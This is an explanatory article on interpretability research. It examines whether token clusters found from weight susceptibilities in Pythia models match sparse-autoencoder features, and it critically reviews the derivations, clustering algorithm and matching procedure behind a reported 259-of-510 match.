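# Do token clusters found from susceptibilities match sparse-autoencoder features and transcoder attribution graphs?

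## What are susceptibility clusters, dictionary features and attribution graphs?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Most of its tools for language models start from activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a text. The best known, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks activations into units called features. Researchers also link features like these into attribution graphs, which trace how the network arrived at a particular output. A newer approach starts from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It measures how parts of the network respond when one token of text, in its context, counts for slightly more in the training data. This response is called a susceptibility, and tokens with similar responses form clusters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker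 and colleagues, 2026) reports 510 such clusters in a small language model, 259 of which matched an SAE feature. Whether this means the two methods found the same structure depends largely on what each measures.

### How a language model predicts a token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Take the sentence *She will leave in March*, and suppose that the model has processed the first four words. Its output at that point is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, *March* among them. Write $x$ for the text so far, $y$ for the token that actually comes next and $w$ for the model's weights. The loss on that token is then

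$$\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w).$$

If a model gives *March* a probability of 0.5, its loss there is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.05, the loss is about 3. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text.

Susceptibility methods cluster tokens in context. A token in context is a pair $xy$, such as *March* together with the words before it. The *March* in *She will leave in March* and the *March* in *the March on Washington* are the same token but different tokens in context.

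Most current language models are transformers. For each position in the text, a transformer has a vector (a list of numbers) to which every layer adds something. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

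$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. At *in*, for example, a head might carry over information from *leave* that makes a time or date more likely to come next. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the neurons), applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at *in* into probabilities for the next token. Each attention head and each MLP layer has its own weights, so each can serve as a component, the part of the network whose response a susceptibility measures.

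The models belong to the Pythia family. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public data in a fixed order, with 154 saved checkpoints each. Gordon and colleagues clustered tokens with a smaller Pythia model of 14 million parameters. The training text is the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets that includes computer code, scientific papers, legal documents and web pages.

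### From neurons to features

Early attempts to interpret such networks neuron by neuron went badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Interference between concepts stays small if few of them are present at once.

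Superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and a neuron can mix concepts without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text has four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training will favour the mixed neuron.

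In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one open model have one main function, where a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations taken separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026) disagreed in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, finding that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly intact. The dispute matters here mainly because Gordon and colleagues compared their clusters against SAE features, and nobody has established that those features are the network's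 true parts.

An SAE is a second, simple network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to understand. Let $h$ be an activation vector, say the residual stream at *March*. The encoder computes a strength for each of $F$ features,

$$f_i(h) = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot h + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of strengths is the sparse code. From it the decoder tries to rebuild the original vector as a weighted sum of feature directions $d_i$, each of length one:

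$$\hat{h} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

The SAE learns the $W$ and $b$ terms and the directions $d_i$. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and the penalty drives most strengths to exactly zero. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The objective has no term for meaning, so people or other language models label each feature afterwards by reading the text on which it fires.

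The experimenter chooses the dictionary size, $F$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For our *March*, we would hope to find something like a months feature, and perhaps another for dates that follow a preposition, though a larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature.

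Like an SAE, a transcoder uses a few active features out of many, but it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because a typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to follow a computation through an MLP layer.

An attribution graph maps the network's computation on a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its weighted arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. For the prompt *She will leave in*, the graph might lead from the tokens *leave* and *in*, through a feature for an upcoming date, to the output *March*.

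### Reading structure from the loss

Susceptibilities come from developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. This field draws on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which concerns the shape of the loss as a function of the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. If the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, the minimum is a bowl, and any move away from zero raises the loss. If the loss is just $a^2$, then $b$ can change without affecting it, so the minimum is a valley and the model is effectively simpler than its two weights suggest. The theory measures this effective complexity with the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. Near zero, the volume with loss below $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ in the bowl and to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$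 in the valley, so the coefficients are 1 and ½. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes training as a competition between fit to the data and complexity in this sense, which can lead a network through distinct stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used estimates of the coefficient to identify such stages in real training runs.

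In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to individual tokens. They asked how a component such as an attention head would respond, to first order, if one token in context were given slightly more weight in the data. This can be estimated without retraining, because a theorem from statistical physics equates the response to a small change with a covariance in the unchanged system. To measure the covariance, one varies the model's weights at random near their trained values, mostly in ways that keep the overall loss low, and records whether changes to the head that hurt prediction in general tend to go with a higher or a lower loss on, for example, *March* after *She will leave in*. Repeating this for every head produces a list of numbers for that token in context, called its susceptibility vector.

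Covariances can reveal a system's internal structure, as Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate with a physical example in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. They simulated a grid of magnetic spins with a wall down the middle, broken by one small gap, and measured how the fluctuations of a single spin covaried with the total of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the spin's own half reached 25 times the covariance with the other half, or more. Someone could use those figures to infer which side of the wall the spin was on without inspecting the grid. A transformer is much less tidy than a grid of spins, and the response a susceptibility measures is an average over weights close to the trained ones. That response differs from what the network does when training continues, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026)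 observes.

A susceptibility cluster is a group of tokens in context whose susceptibility vectors lie close to each other and apart from the rest. Gordon and colleagues computed vectors for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, with attention heads as the components. One of their clusters contains *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* after a subject, and another contains months and seasons. In *She will leave in March*, *will* is an example of the first type and *March* of the second.

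The clusters reflect how a token is used, not just how it is spelled. Asterisks for multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks that mark emphasis in formatted text. The letters *h*, *u*, *y*, *o* and *w* share a cluster when they are variable names after a multiplication sign.

### Two measurements of the same text

Researchers inspect clusters and features in the same way, by reading lists of snippets that have something in common, but the two come from different measurements. An SAE is trained on activations from a network whose weights stay fixed. Its training does not use the next-token loss, so a direction that later layers do not use can still get a feature if it helps the reconstruction. A susceptibility is calculated from losses as the weights vary, without comparing activation vectors. The two measurements also differ in token position. The model computes the residual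 stream vector at *March* after reading *March*, while the loss on *March* measures the prediction it made one step earlier, at *in*.

Agreement between susceptibility clusters and dictionary features would be informative because the two methods use different information about the network. If a cluster of months matched a feature for months, then tokens that the network represents similarly would also be tokens whose prediction depends on its weights in similar ways, which neither method guarantees by construction. Agreement between two methods that work from the same activations would be expected and less informative.

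The matches may have a simpler explanation, however, which is that both methods run on English text. *March* and *April* appear in similar contexts, so almost any procedure that sorts tokens by how they are used will tend to group them. Where a cluster contains only occurrences of a single token, such as a bracket, a text search would find much of the same group without a model. In Gordon and colleagues' own theory, tokens should cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons in the data, provided that the model has come to respond to those reasons. Only that last condition is about the network, and counting matches cannot isolate it without some estimate of how many matches the text would produce by itself.

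## How are tokens grouped by susceptibility?

Tokens are grouped by computing a list of susceptibilities for each token in context, then looking for dense groups among those lists.

### The response of one component

Let $w^*$ stand for a model's trained weights and $C$ for one component, such as an attention head. Call the weights inside the component $v$ and all the others $u$. To probe the component, Baker and colleagues use the rise in the model's average loss $L$ when only $v$ departs from its trained value:

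$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u-u^*)\,[L(w)-L(w^*)].$$

The factor $\delta(u-u^*)$ keeps everything outside the component at its trained setting. The susceptibility of $C$ to a token in context $xy$ is minus the covariance of this quantity with the loss on $xy$, measured relative to the average loss:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\right].$$

The covariance is over random weights $w$ with the distribution

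$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on a sample of text. The first term makes weights with a high loss unlikely, and more so as $n\beta$ grows. The second keeps the weights near $w^*$. Without it the distribution would cover entirely different networks, and nobody could sample it in practice. In Bayesian terms, this is a posterior localised at the trained weights.

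Suppose a head has three equally likely settings, which raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. In the same settings, the loss on *March* after *She will leave in* rises by 0, 0.2 and 0.4 relative to the average loss. The covariance of the two is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. If the relative loss on *March* fell by the same amounts instead, the susceptibility would be +0.013.

The theorem that links this number to giving *March* more weight in the data takes only a short calculation, which Elliott and Murfet set out in general form. Mix a little extra $xy$ into the data, in proportion $h$. The average loss changes from $L$ to $L + h(\ell_{xy} - L)$, and the posterior average of $\phi_C$ becomes

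$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_h = \frac{\int \phi_C\, e^{-n\beta[L + h(\ell_{xy}-L)]}\,\pi\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta[L + h(\ell_{xy}-L)]}\,\pi\,dw},$$

where $\pi$ is the factor that keeps the weights near $w^*$. Now differentiate at $h=0$. The exponential in the numerator brings down a factor $-n\beta(\ell_{xy}-L)$, and the denominator contributes a product of two averages:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -n\beta\left(\langle\phi_C(\ell_{xy}-L)\rangle - \langle\phi_C\rangle\langle\ell_{xy}-L\rangle\right) = n\beta\,\chi^C_{xy}.$$

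The bracket is the covariance. Extra weight on $xy$ makes settings with low loss on $xy$ more probable. If those settings also tend to have low $\phi_C$, the average of $\phi_C$ goes down.

The response to any other shift in the data, say towards legal documents, is the average susceptibility of the tokens in the new data. Baker and colleagues tested this by measuring the responses to whole datasets separately and comparing them with averages over tokens. The correlation was 0.958 and the fitted slope was 9.79, against a predicted 10.

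### Sampling the weights

The remaining problem is to draw weights from the posterior. The standard tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with noise added at every step. For the weights $v$ of one component, the rule is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(u^*, v_t) + \gamma(v_t - v^*)\right] + \eta_t,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a small batch of text, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$. The gradient pushes towards a lower loss, the second term pulls back towards the trained weights, and the noise keeps the weights moving. Over many steps, the settings that this process visits approximate draws from the posterior.

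Each component needs its own chain of steps with the rest of the network frozen. Another chain, in which every weight moves, gives the average of $\ell_{xy}-L$ under the full posterior. The resulting susceptibility estimate is off by a factor that differs between components but is the same for every token. Elliott and Murfet point out that dividing each component's values by their standard deviation removes this factor exactly, which is one reason to standardise the data before clustering.

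For Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 3 and $\gamma$ to 300. They ran four chains and took 100 draws from each, with 55 steps between draws. They used a variant of the rule that adapts the step size to each weight. Each susceptibility estimate therefore uses about 400 draws, and successive draws are not independent.

### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility as expression. Changes to the head that damage the model overall also raise the loss on $xy$, as expected if the head helps predict $y$ after $x$. They interpret a positive susceptibility as suppression. In this case, changes to the head that damage the model overall lower the loss on $xy$, perhaps because the head normally favours some other continuation.

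The second reading is a little too strong. The formula subtracts the average loss, so a token can have a positive susceptibility even if damage to the head makes it harder to predict, as long as its loss rises less than the average token's. A positive value may mean only that the head matters less for this token than for the average token.

The terms do fit one well-understood case. Baker and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, 16 attention heads and no MLPs. Earlier studies had located its induction circuit, a set of heads that together continue repeated sequences. If *the cat* occurs once and *the* comes up again, the circuit makes *cat* more likely. Baker and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to each layer's susceptibilities. The second direction separated the circuit's five heads from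 the others. Those five heads expressed repeated sequences and the rest suppressed them. The second direction also picked out the circuit in the three other training runs they examined.

The first direction accounted for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. All the heads responded alike along it, and it mostly reflected where words begin and end. The separation of the induction circuit came from less than 2% of the variance in either layer, so any method that compares raw susceptibility vectors will mainly pick up the shared response.

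An early result from the same model suggested that susceptibilities distinguish uses of a token. In text from scientific papers, one head's susceptibilities for *to* formed two separate groups, positive for the ordinary word and negative inside LaTeX commands that print an arrow. Another head's susceptibilities separated the slash in web addresses from the slash between alternatives, as in *and/or*.

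Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, followed the model through training. They gave each token in context a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted the vectors with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into a picture while keeping nearby points together as far as possible. As the induction circuit formed, repeated sequences moved away from word endings in the plot. A group of space tokens also split off, roughly ordered by how many spaces came before them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, but they don't have a complete account of one. The overall layout was similar in four training runs.

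However, UMAP can distort distances and densities, and people easily see groups in a picture even when there are none. Gordon and colleagues used UMAP only for illustration and looked for clusters in the original vectors.

### Why similar tokens land close together

Their explanation for the clusters starts from the data alone. The probabilities $q(y\mid x)$ form a table with a column for every context $x$ and a row for every token $y$. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simpler tables, each the product of a pattern over contexts $v_\alpha$, a pattern over continuations $u_\alpha$ and a strength $s_\alpha$, the singular value. Each pair of patterns is called a mode. For example, a mode could pair contexts that end in *United* with the continuation *States*.

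Any single token in context can then be described by how strongly $x$ belongs to each context pattern and $y$ to each continuation pattern. The product of the two is a propensity:

$$s_{\alpha\beta}(xy) = v_\alpha(x)\,u_\beta(y).$$

The model's losses also form a table over contexts and tokens, so the same patterns can serve as a basis for them. Write $\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w)$ for the coefficients. The loss on one token in context and the average loss are then

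$$\ell_{xy}(w) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\Phi_{\alpha\beta}(w), \qquad L(w) = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,\Phi_{\alpha\alpha}(w).$$

A covariance with a sum is a sum of covariances. Substituting both expressions into the definition of the susceptibility, and collecting the components into a vector, gives

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

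Here $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the vector of responses to one pair of patterns, with entries $-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi_C, \Phi_{\alpha\beta}]$, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every token. The propensities depend only on the data, while the responses depend on the model. For two tokens in context, $\bar\chi$ cancels:

$$\chi_{xy} - \chi_{x'y'} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\left[s_{\alpha\beta}(xy) - s_{\alpha\beta}(x'y')\right]\chi_{\alpha\beta}.$$

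If $y$ follows $x$ for much the same reasons that $y'$ follows $x'$, the propensities are close and so are the vectors. The vectors can also be close because the model doesn't respond to the patterns on which the two tokens differ. Gordon and colleagues discuss both cases. The differences in propensities could also cancel out. A Pythia-14M vector has 32 numbers, and the vocabulary alone has 50,304 tokens, so very different sets of propensities must sometimes give nearly the same vector. Two tokens with close vectors therefore need not follow their contexts for similar reasons.

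Gordon and colleagues illustrate modes with text after a full stop. Suppose there are three equally common contexts. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and each follows the third half the time. With one column per context, the table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because each context has probability 1/3, the matrix to decompose is $M/\sqrt3$. Multiplying it by its transpose gives

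$$\frac13 MM^T = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac54 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac54 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/3. The singular values are their square roots, $1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt3$. The stronger mode pairs all three contexts with an equal mix of capital and newline. The weaker one is a contrast, in which the first context counts positively and the second negatively, as do the capital and the newline. The ambiguous context has no part in the contrast.

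The same calculation gives the propensities. Each column heading below names the context pattern first and the continuation pattern second. The table omits a third context pattern, whose singular value is zero.

| Token in context | Shared, shared | Shared, contrast | Contrast, shared | Contrast, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, where a capital always follows | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
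| Newline, where a newline always follows | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capital, where either can follow | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Newline, where either can follow | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The capital in the first row and the newline in the second both score 0.87 on the contrast mode, because two negatives multiply to a positive. They are identical on the matched pairs and differ only on the mixed pairs in the middle columns. This complicates the usual account of a cluster, in which the members share a high propensity for one mode, meaning a context pattern and its own continuation pattern.

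In Pythia-14M, one cluster consists mostly of newlines after a full stop, while sentence openers such as *However* and *Therefore* appear in other clusters. This separation means either that the model's responses to mixed pairs are important or that the modes of real text are much finer than those of the example. Nobody can check this directly, because computing the modes would require the probability of every token after every possible context. The theory gives a reason to expect clusters, but the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode remains a hypothesis.

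### From vectors to 510 clusters

Gordon and colleagues sampled the 13 Pile subsets equally, so computer-generated mathematics problems made up as much of the sample as general web pages did. This helps explain why so many of the clusters concern brackets, exponents and variable names.

They first rescaled each component's values to mean zero and standard deviation one. Then, for each token in context, they subtracted the mean across components to remove the response shared by all components. They describe this as equivalent to removing the first principal component, which accounts for 71% of the variance in Pythia-14M. The clusters are therefore based on roughly the remaining 29%. After this step, a value shows whether a component responds more or less than the others to the same token, and no longer indicates expression or suppression by itself.

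Next they linked each token in context to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of a link between points $i$ and $j$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \chi_i-\chi_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its 45th neighbour. Points in sparse regions have a larger $\sigma$, so they can still form strong links over longer distances.

A good cluster in this graph has strong links inside and weak links to the outside. Conductance measures this separation, and lower values are better. For a group $S$, it is the total weight of links that leave $S$, divided by the total weight of links at the members of $S$ (or at the points outside $S$, if that is smaller). If the links at the members add up to 1,000 and 100 of that leads outside, the conductance is 0.1.

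Checking every possible group is infeasible, so the algorithm starts from one random point, the seed. It follows a random walk along the links, and at each step the walk has a 0.001 probability of jumping back to the seed. The more often the walk visits a point, the higher that point's score, known as personalised PageRank. With the chosen settings, about 10,000 points score above zero. The algorithm sorts these from highest to lowest and cuts the list where the points above the cut have the lowest conductance.

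If the best group contains more than 99% of the scored points, the seed lay in the dense main body of the data, and the algorithm removes all the scored points from the pool of possible seeds. If the group has fewer than 20 members, the algorithm removes only the seed. Any other group counts as a cluster, and the algorithm removes its members from the pool. The search stops when less than 0.1% of the points remain in the pool.

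The rules set no upper limit on conductance, so a poorly separated group can pass if its size is right. Gordon and colleagues mention a conductance threshold among the choices that affect the results, but their published list of settings doesn't include one. They also write that each token belongs to exactly one cluster, but the algorithm as printed only stops points already in a cluster from becoming seeds, so a later walk could include them in a second cluster.

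The procedure found 510 clusters, with an average of 976 tokens each. If the clusters do not overlap, they cover about 64% of the tokens. There are fewer distinct patterns than clusters. At least four clusters consist of *and*, mostly in lists, and two contain *States* after *United*.

### What the clusters contain

Gordon and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 label each cluster, then reviewed the labels themselves. They also read 30 random members from each of 12 clusters, some picked at random and others as good examples of a type. In seven clusters, including all the randomly picked ones, more than 90% of the sampled members fitted a single theme. The share fell below 75% in only one of the 12. Members that didn't fit the theme were often close to it, such as years and the word *date* in the cluster of months and seasons.

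Opening brackets, like asterisks, are split by use, with one cluster for those in $f(x)$ and another for those before a multiple-choice option. The dollar signs that begin and end a LaTeX formula are in separate clusters. The token *00* is in one cluster when it gives the minutes in a time of day and in another when it appears in hexadecimal code.

Different tokens also share clusters when they have the same role. One cluster contains *to*, *on*, *by* and *in* after passive verbs and similar phrases. Another contains the digits 4 to 7 as exponents, and another contains *second*, *third* and *remainder* after *the* in mathematics problems.

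On average, the tokens in a cluster vary little. Their average entropy, a measure of variety, was 1.23, which corresponds to between two and four equally common tokens, depending on the unit (Gordon and colleagues do not state it). In a significant minority of clusters, nearly every member is the same token after the same word, as in the fixed phrases *based on* and *a lot*. The theory predicts such clusters, because a pair of tokens that always occur together is the simplest kind of mode.

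### Noise and larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters depend on the shape of the loss or would arise from any random disturbance of the weights. They set $n\beta$ to zero, which removes the loss from the posterior and leaves Gaussian noise around the trained weights, and repeated the analysis on the same tokens.

The noise version gave 288 clusters with an average of 567 members, covering at most 21% of the tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and the cluster for the bracket that opens an HTML tag disappeared. The components also responded more alike. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance, which left less information for telling tokens apart.

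This is good evidence that the loss term improves the measurement, but the shape of the loss may not be the whole reason. Without the loss term, the weights also move further in directions where the loss is steep, so the disturbance differs in size as well as shape. A tighter control would use noise that raises the average loss by the same amount in both versions.

Gordon and colleagues also tested the 510 groups of tokens in larger Pythia models, keeping the groups the same but rebuilding the graph from each model's susceptibilities. The groups still had a conductance well below 1, whereas random sets of tokens were close to 1. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because a random collection of closing brackets would probably also have a lower conductance than a random collection of tokens, whatever the model had learned about brackets.

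Searching for new clusters in the larger models gave fewer of them, and most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M.

| Model | Attention heads | MLP layers | Components reported | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 24 | 6 | 32 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 48 | 6 | 56 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 48 | 6 | 56 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 12 | 158 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 24 | 410 | 241 |
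| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 24 | 410 | 249 |

Gordon and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why larger models have fewer clusters: more weights are harder to sample, distances are noisier in longer vectors, and a larger model may respond to more modes at once, which would blur the groups. They do not suggest that larger models have learned fewer patterns, which would be odd. Vector length cannot be the only cause, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M have vectors of the same length, yet Pythia-70M has 104 fewer clusters.

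Gordon and colleagues describe the components counted in the table as attention heads, and in an appendix they give the number as layers times heads per layer. That formula gives 24 for Pythia-14M, but they report 32. In all six models, the reported number equals the number of attention heads plus the number of MLP layers plus two. The last two may be the matrices that convert tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into predictions at the end, although the paper does not identify them. If the count does include the MLP layers, the clusters reflect how those layers respond as well as the heads, which makes a comparison with transcoders more natural than the paper's description suggests.

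## What did the first comparison with autoencoder features find?

Gordon and colleagues found a matching SAE feature for 259 of their 510 clusters, or 50.8%. A feature counted as a match if it was active on at least 80% of a small sample from the cluster. The clusters came from Pythia-14M, but the features came from Pythia-70M because trained SAEs weren't available for the smaller model.

Gordon and colleagues took their SAEs from *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which used them to study whether different language models learn similar features. Each SAE has 32,768 features and works on the residual stream at one layer. Gordon and colleagues used the SAEs for layers 2, 3 and 4 of a six-layer model (numbered from 0), reasoning that middle layers usually have the most interpretable features. Each cluster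 could therefore match any of 98,304 features.

### The matching procedure

For each cluster, Gordon and colleagues sampled up to 30 tokens. They ran Pythia-70M on a window of about 60 tokens centered on each one to get the strength of every feature at every position.

A feature counted as active on the target if its strength there was at least

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{90},\ 0.1),$$

where $\tau_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of that feature's strengths across the window. The percentile is meant to ensure that the feature is unusually active at the target compared with the surrounding text. But most SAE features are active on very few tokens. If a feature is active at five or fewer of the 60 positions, its 90th percentile is zero and the threshold falls to 0.1. This is a low bar, since the strengths in the two examples that Gordon and colleagues plot go up to about 6.

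The rule is much stricter for features that respond to something common in the window. Suppose a feature responds to multiplication signs, and the window contains 12 of them, each producing a response of similar strength. Only the top six can reach the 90th percentile, so the target has about an even chance of passing. Algebra problems repeat the same few symbols, so the rule may have rejected some good matches there. The percentile also depends on the text after the target, which doesn't affect the feature's strength at the target.

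A feature's activation frequency is the share of sampled tokens on which it was active, which this report uses as an estimate of recall. Gordon and colleagues ranked the features by their average strength on the targets and chose as the match the first one with an activation frequency of at least 80% (24 of 30 tokens). They do not state how far down the ranking they looked. Because they stopped at the first match, a lower-ranked feature could fit the cluster better than the one they list.

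Gordon and colleagues then checked how often the matched feature was active elsewhere. They drew 20 other clusters at random, took up to 30 tokens from each and applied the same threshold. For almost all of the 259 matches, this baseline was below 5%. The main text includes a low baseline in its definition of a match, while the appendix requires only the 80%.

A feature can have a baseline below 5% without being specific to the cluster under test. Each of the 20 clusters in the baseline sample supplies about 5% of it, so a feature could be active on every token of one of them and still score only 5%. Suppose a feature is active on every opening bracket. Judging by their labels, about eight of the 510 clusters consist mainly of opening brackets. If one of the eight is under test, the other seven make up 1.4% of the remaining clusters, so the feature's expected baseline is about 1.4%. The feature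 would look highly specific to, say, brackets before multiple-choice options, although it doesn't distinguish them from other opening brackets.

### What matched and what did not

Gordon and colleagues illustrate two matches in detail:

| Cluster | Matched feature | Active on the cluster | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| C95: opening parenthesis after a function name, as in $f(x)$ | Layer 3, number 834 | 93.3% | 4.3% |
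| C250: *True* or *False* as the answer to a maths problem | Layer 4, number 16089 | 90% | 0.2% |

The second match is more impressive because the cluster contains two different words with the same role, and the feature was active on only about one of roughly 600 baseline tokens.

The first is harder to interpret. A baseline of 4.3% is about what we would expect if the feature were active on most of one other cluster in the baseline sample. The obvious candidate is C349, which has almost the same label as C95 and the same matching feature. A third cluster, C81, also consists of opening parentheses after function names, but it has no match. Similarly, *with* after *associated* has two clusters, and only one has a match. These clusters may differ in ways that their labels miss. The procedure is also noisy near the passing threshold. With 30 tokens, a feature active on 70% of a cluster would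 pass about one time in six, and a feature active on 85% would fail about as often.

The full list of clusters shows that those built around a fixed phrase tend to match an autoencoder feature, while those for higher-level patterns tend not to. Gordon and colleagues list 23 fixed-phrase clusters, such as *States* after *United* or *on* after *based*, and 20 of them have a match. They also list 18 examples of higher-level patterns, in which different tokens share a role or the pattern spans a longer stretch of text. Only three of those have a match. They are comparison words such as *smaller* and *greater*, adverbs such as *thus* and *therefore*, and the double space between multiple-choice options. Both lists are small and hand-picked, but the difference is very large.

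The first section used *She will leave in March* to illustrate two clusters, one of *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* and one of months and seasons. Neither has a matching autoencoder feature. This casts some doubt on the claim that the two methods recover similar structure, because clusters that group different tokens by function are Gordon and colleagues' main evidence that susceptibilities capture more than a token's identity.

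The SAEs probably do have features for months, but ones too narrow to match the cluster. Lan and colleagues found 126 calendar features in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that they could pair with features in a larger Pythia model. If one feature is active on *March* and another on *September*, neither will cover 80% of a cluster that mixes the months, even though together they might cover it almost perfectly. The test considered only single features and only one dictionary size, which partly determines how narrow the features are.

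The opposite also happened, with several clusters matched to one feature. Four clusters of *and* have the same match, feature 1172 in layer 2. This is easy to understand if the clustering divided *and* more finely than the SAE did. Feature 1074 in layer 3 is stranger. It is the listed match for five clusters:

- *D* at the start of a function name in computer code
- *Let* at the start of a maths problem
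- the variable *v* after *Let*
- *usepackage* in LaTeX documents
- part of the address format in a company's emails

These five clusters share no obvious theme, but all come from text that repeats the same formula many times, so the feature may respond to repetition or to highly predictable text in general. If so, it doesn't represent any of the five patterns, and all five matches are misleading. Feature 6666 in layer 4 has a similarly mixed set of clusters, including *are* after *minutes* in time problems and part of a journal's name in citation codes. The 259 matches therefore involve fewer than 259 features, and some of those features may have little to do with the labels on their clusters.

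The comparison also has a selection problem, because Gordon and colleagues chose each feature for its strong activation on the sampled tokens, then calculated its activation frequency on the same tokens. With so many features to choose from, some will be active more often on those 30 tokens than on the rest of the cluster. The usual remedy is to choose the feature on one sample and score it on another, and the average cluster had plenty of tokens for a second sample.

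### Which autoencoders, and which model?

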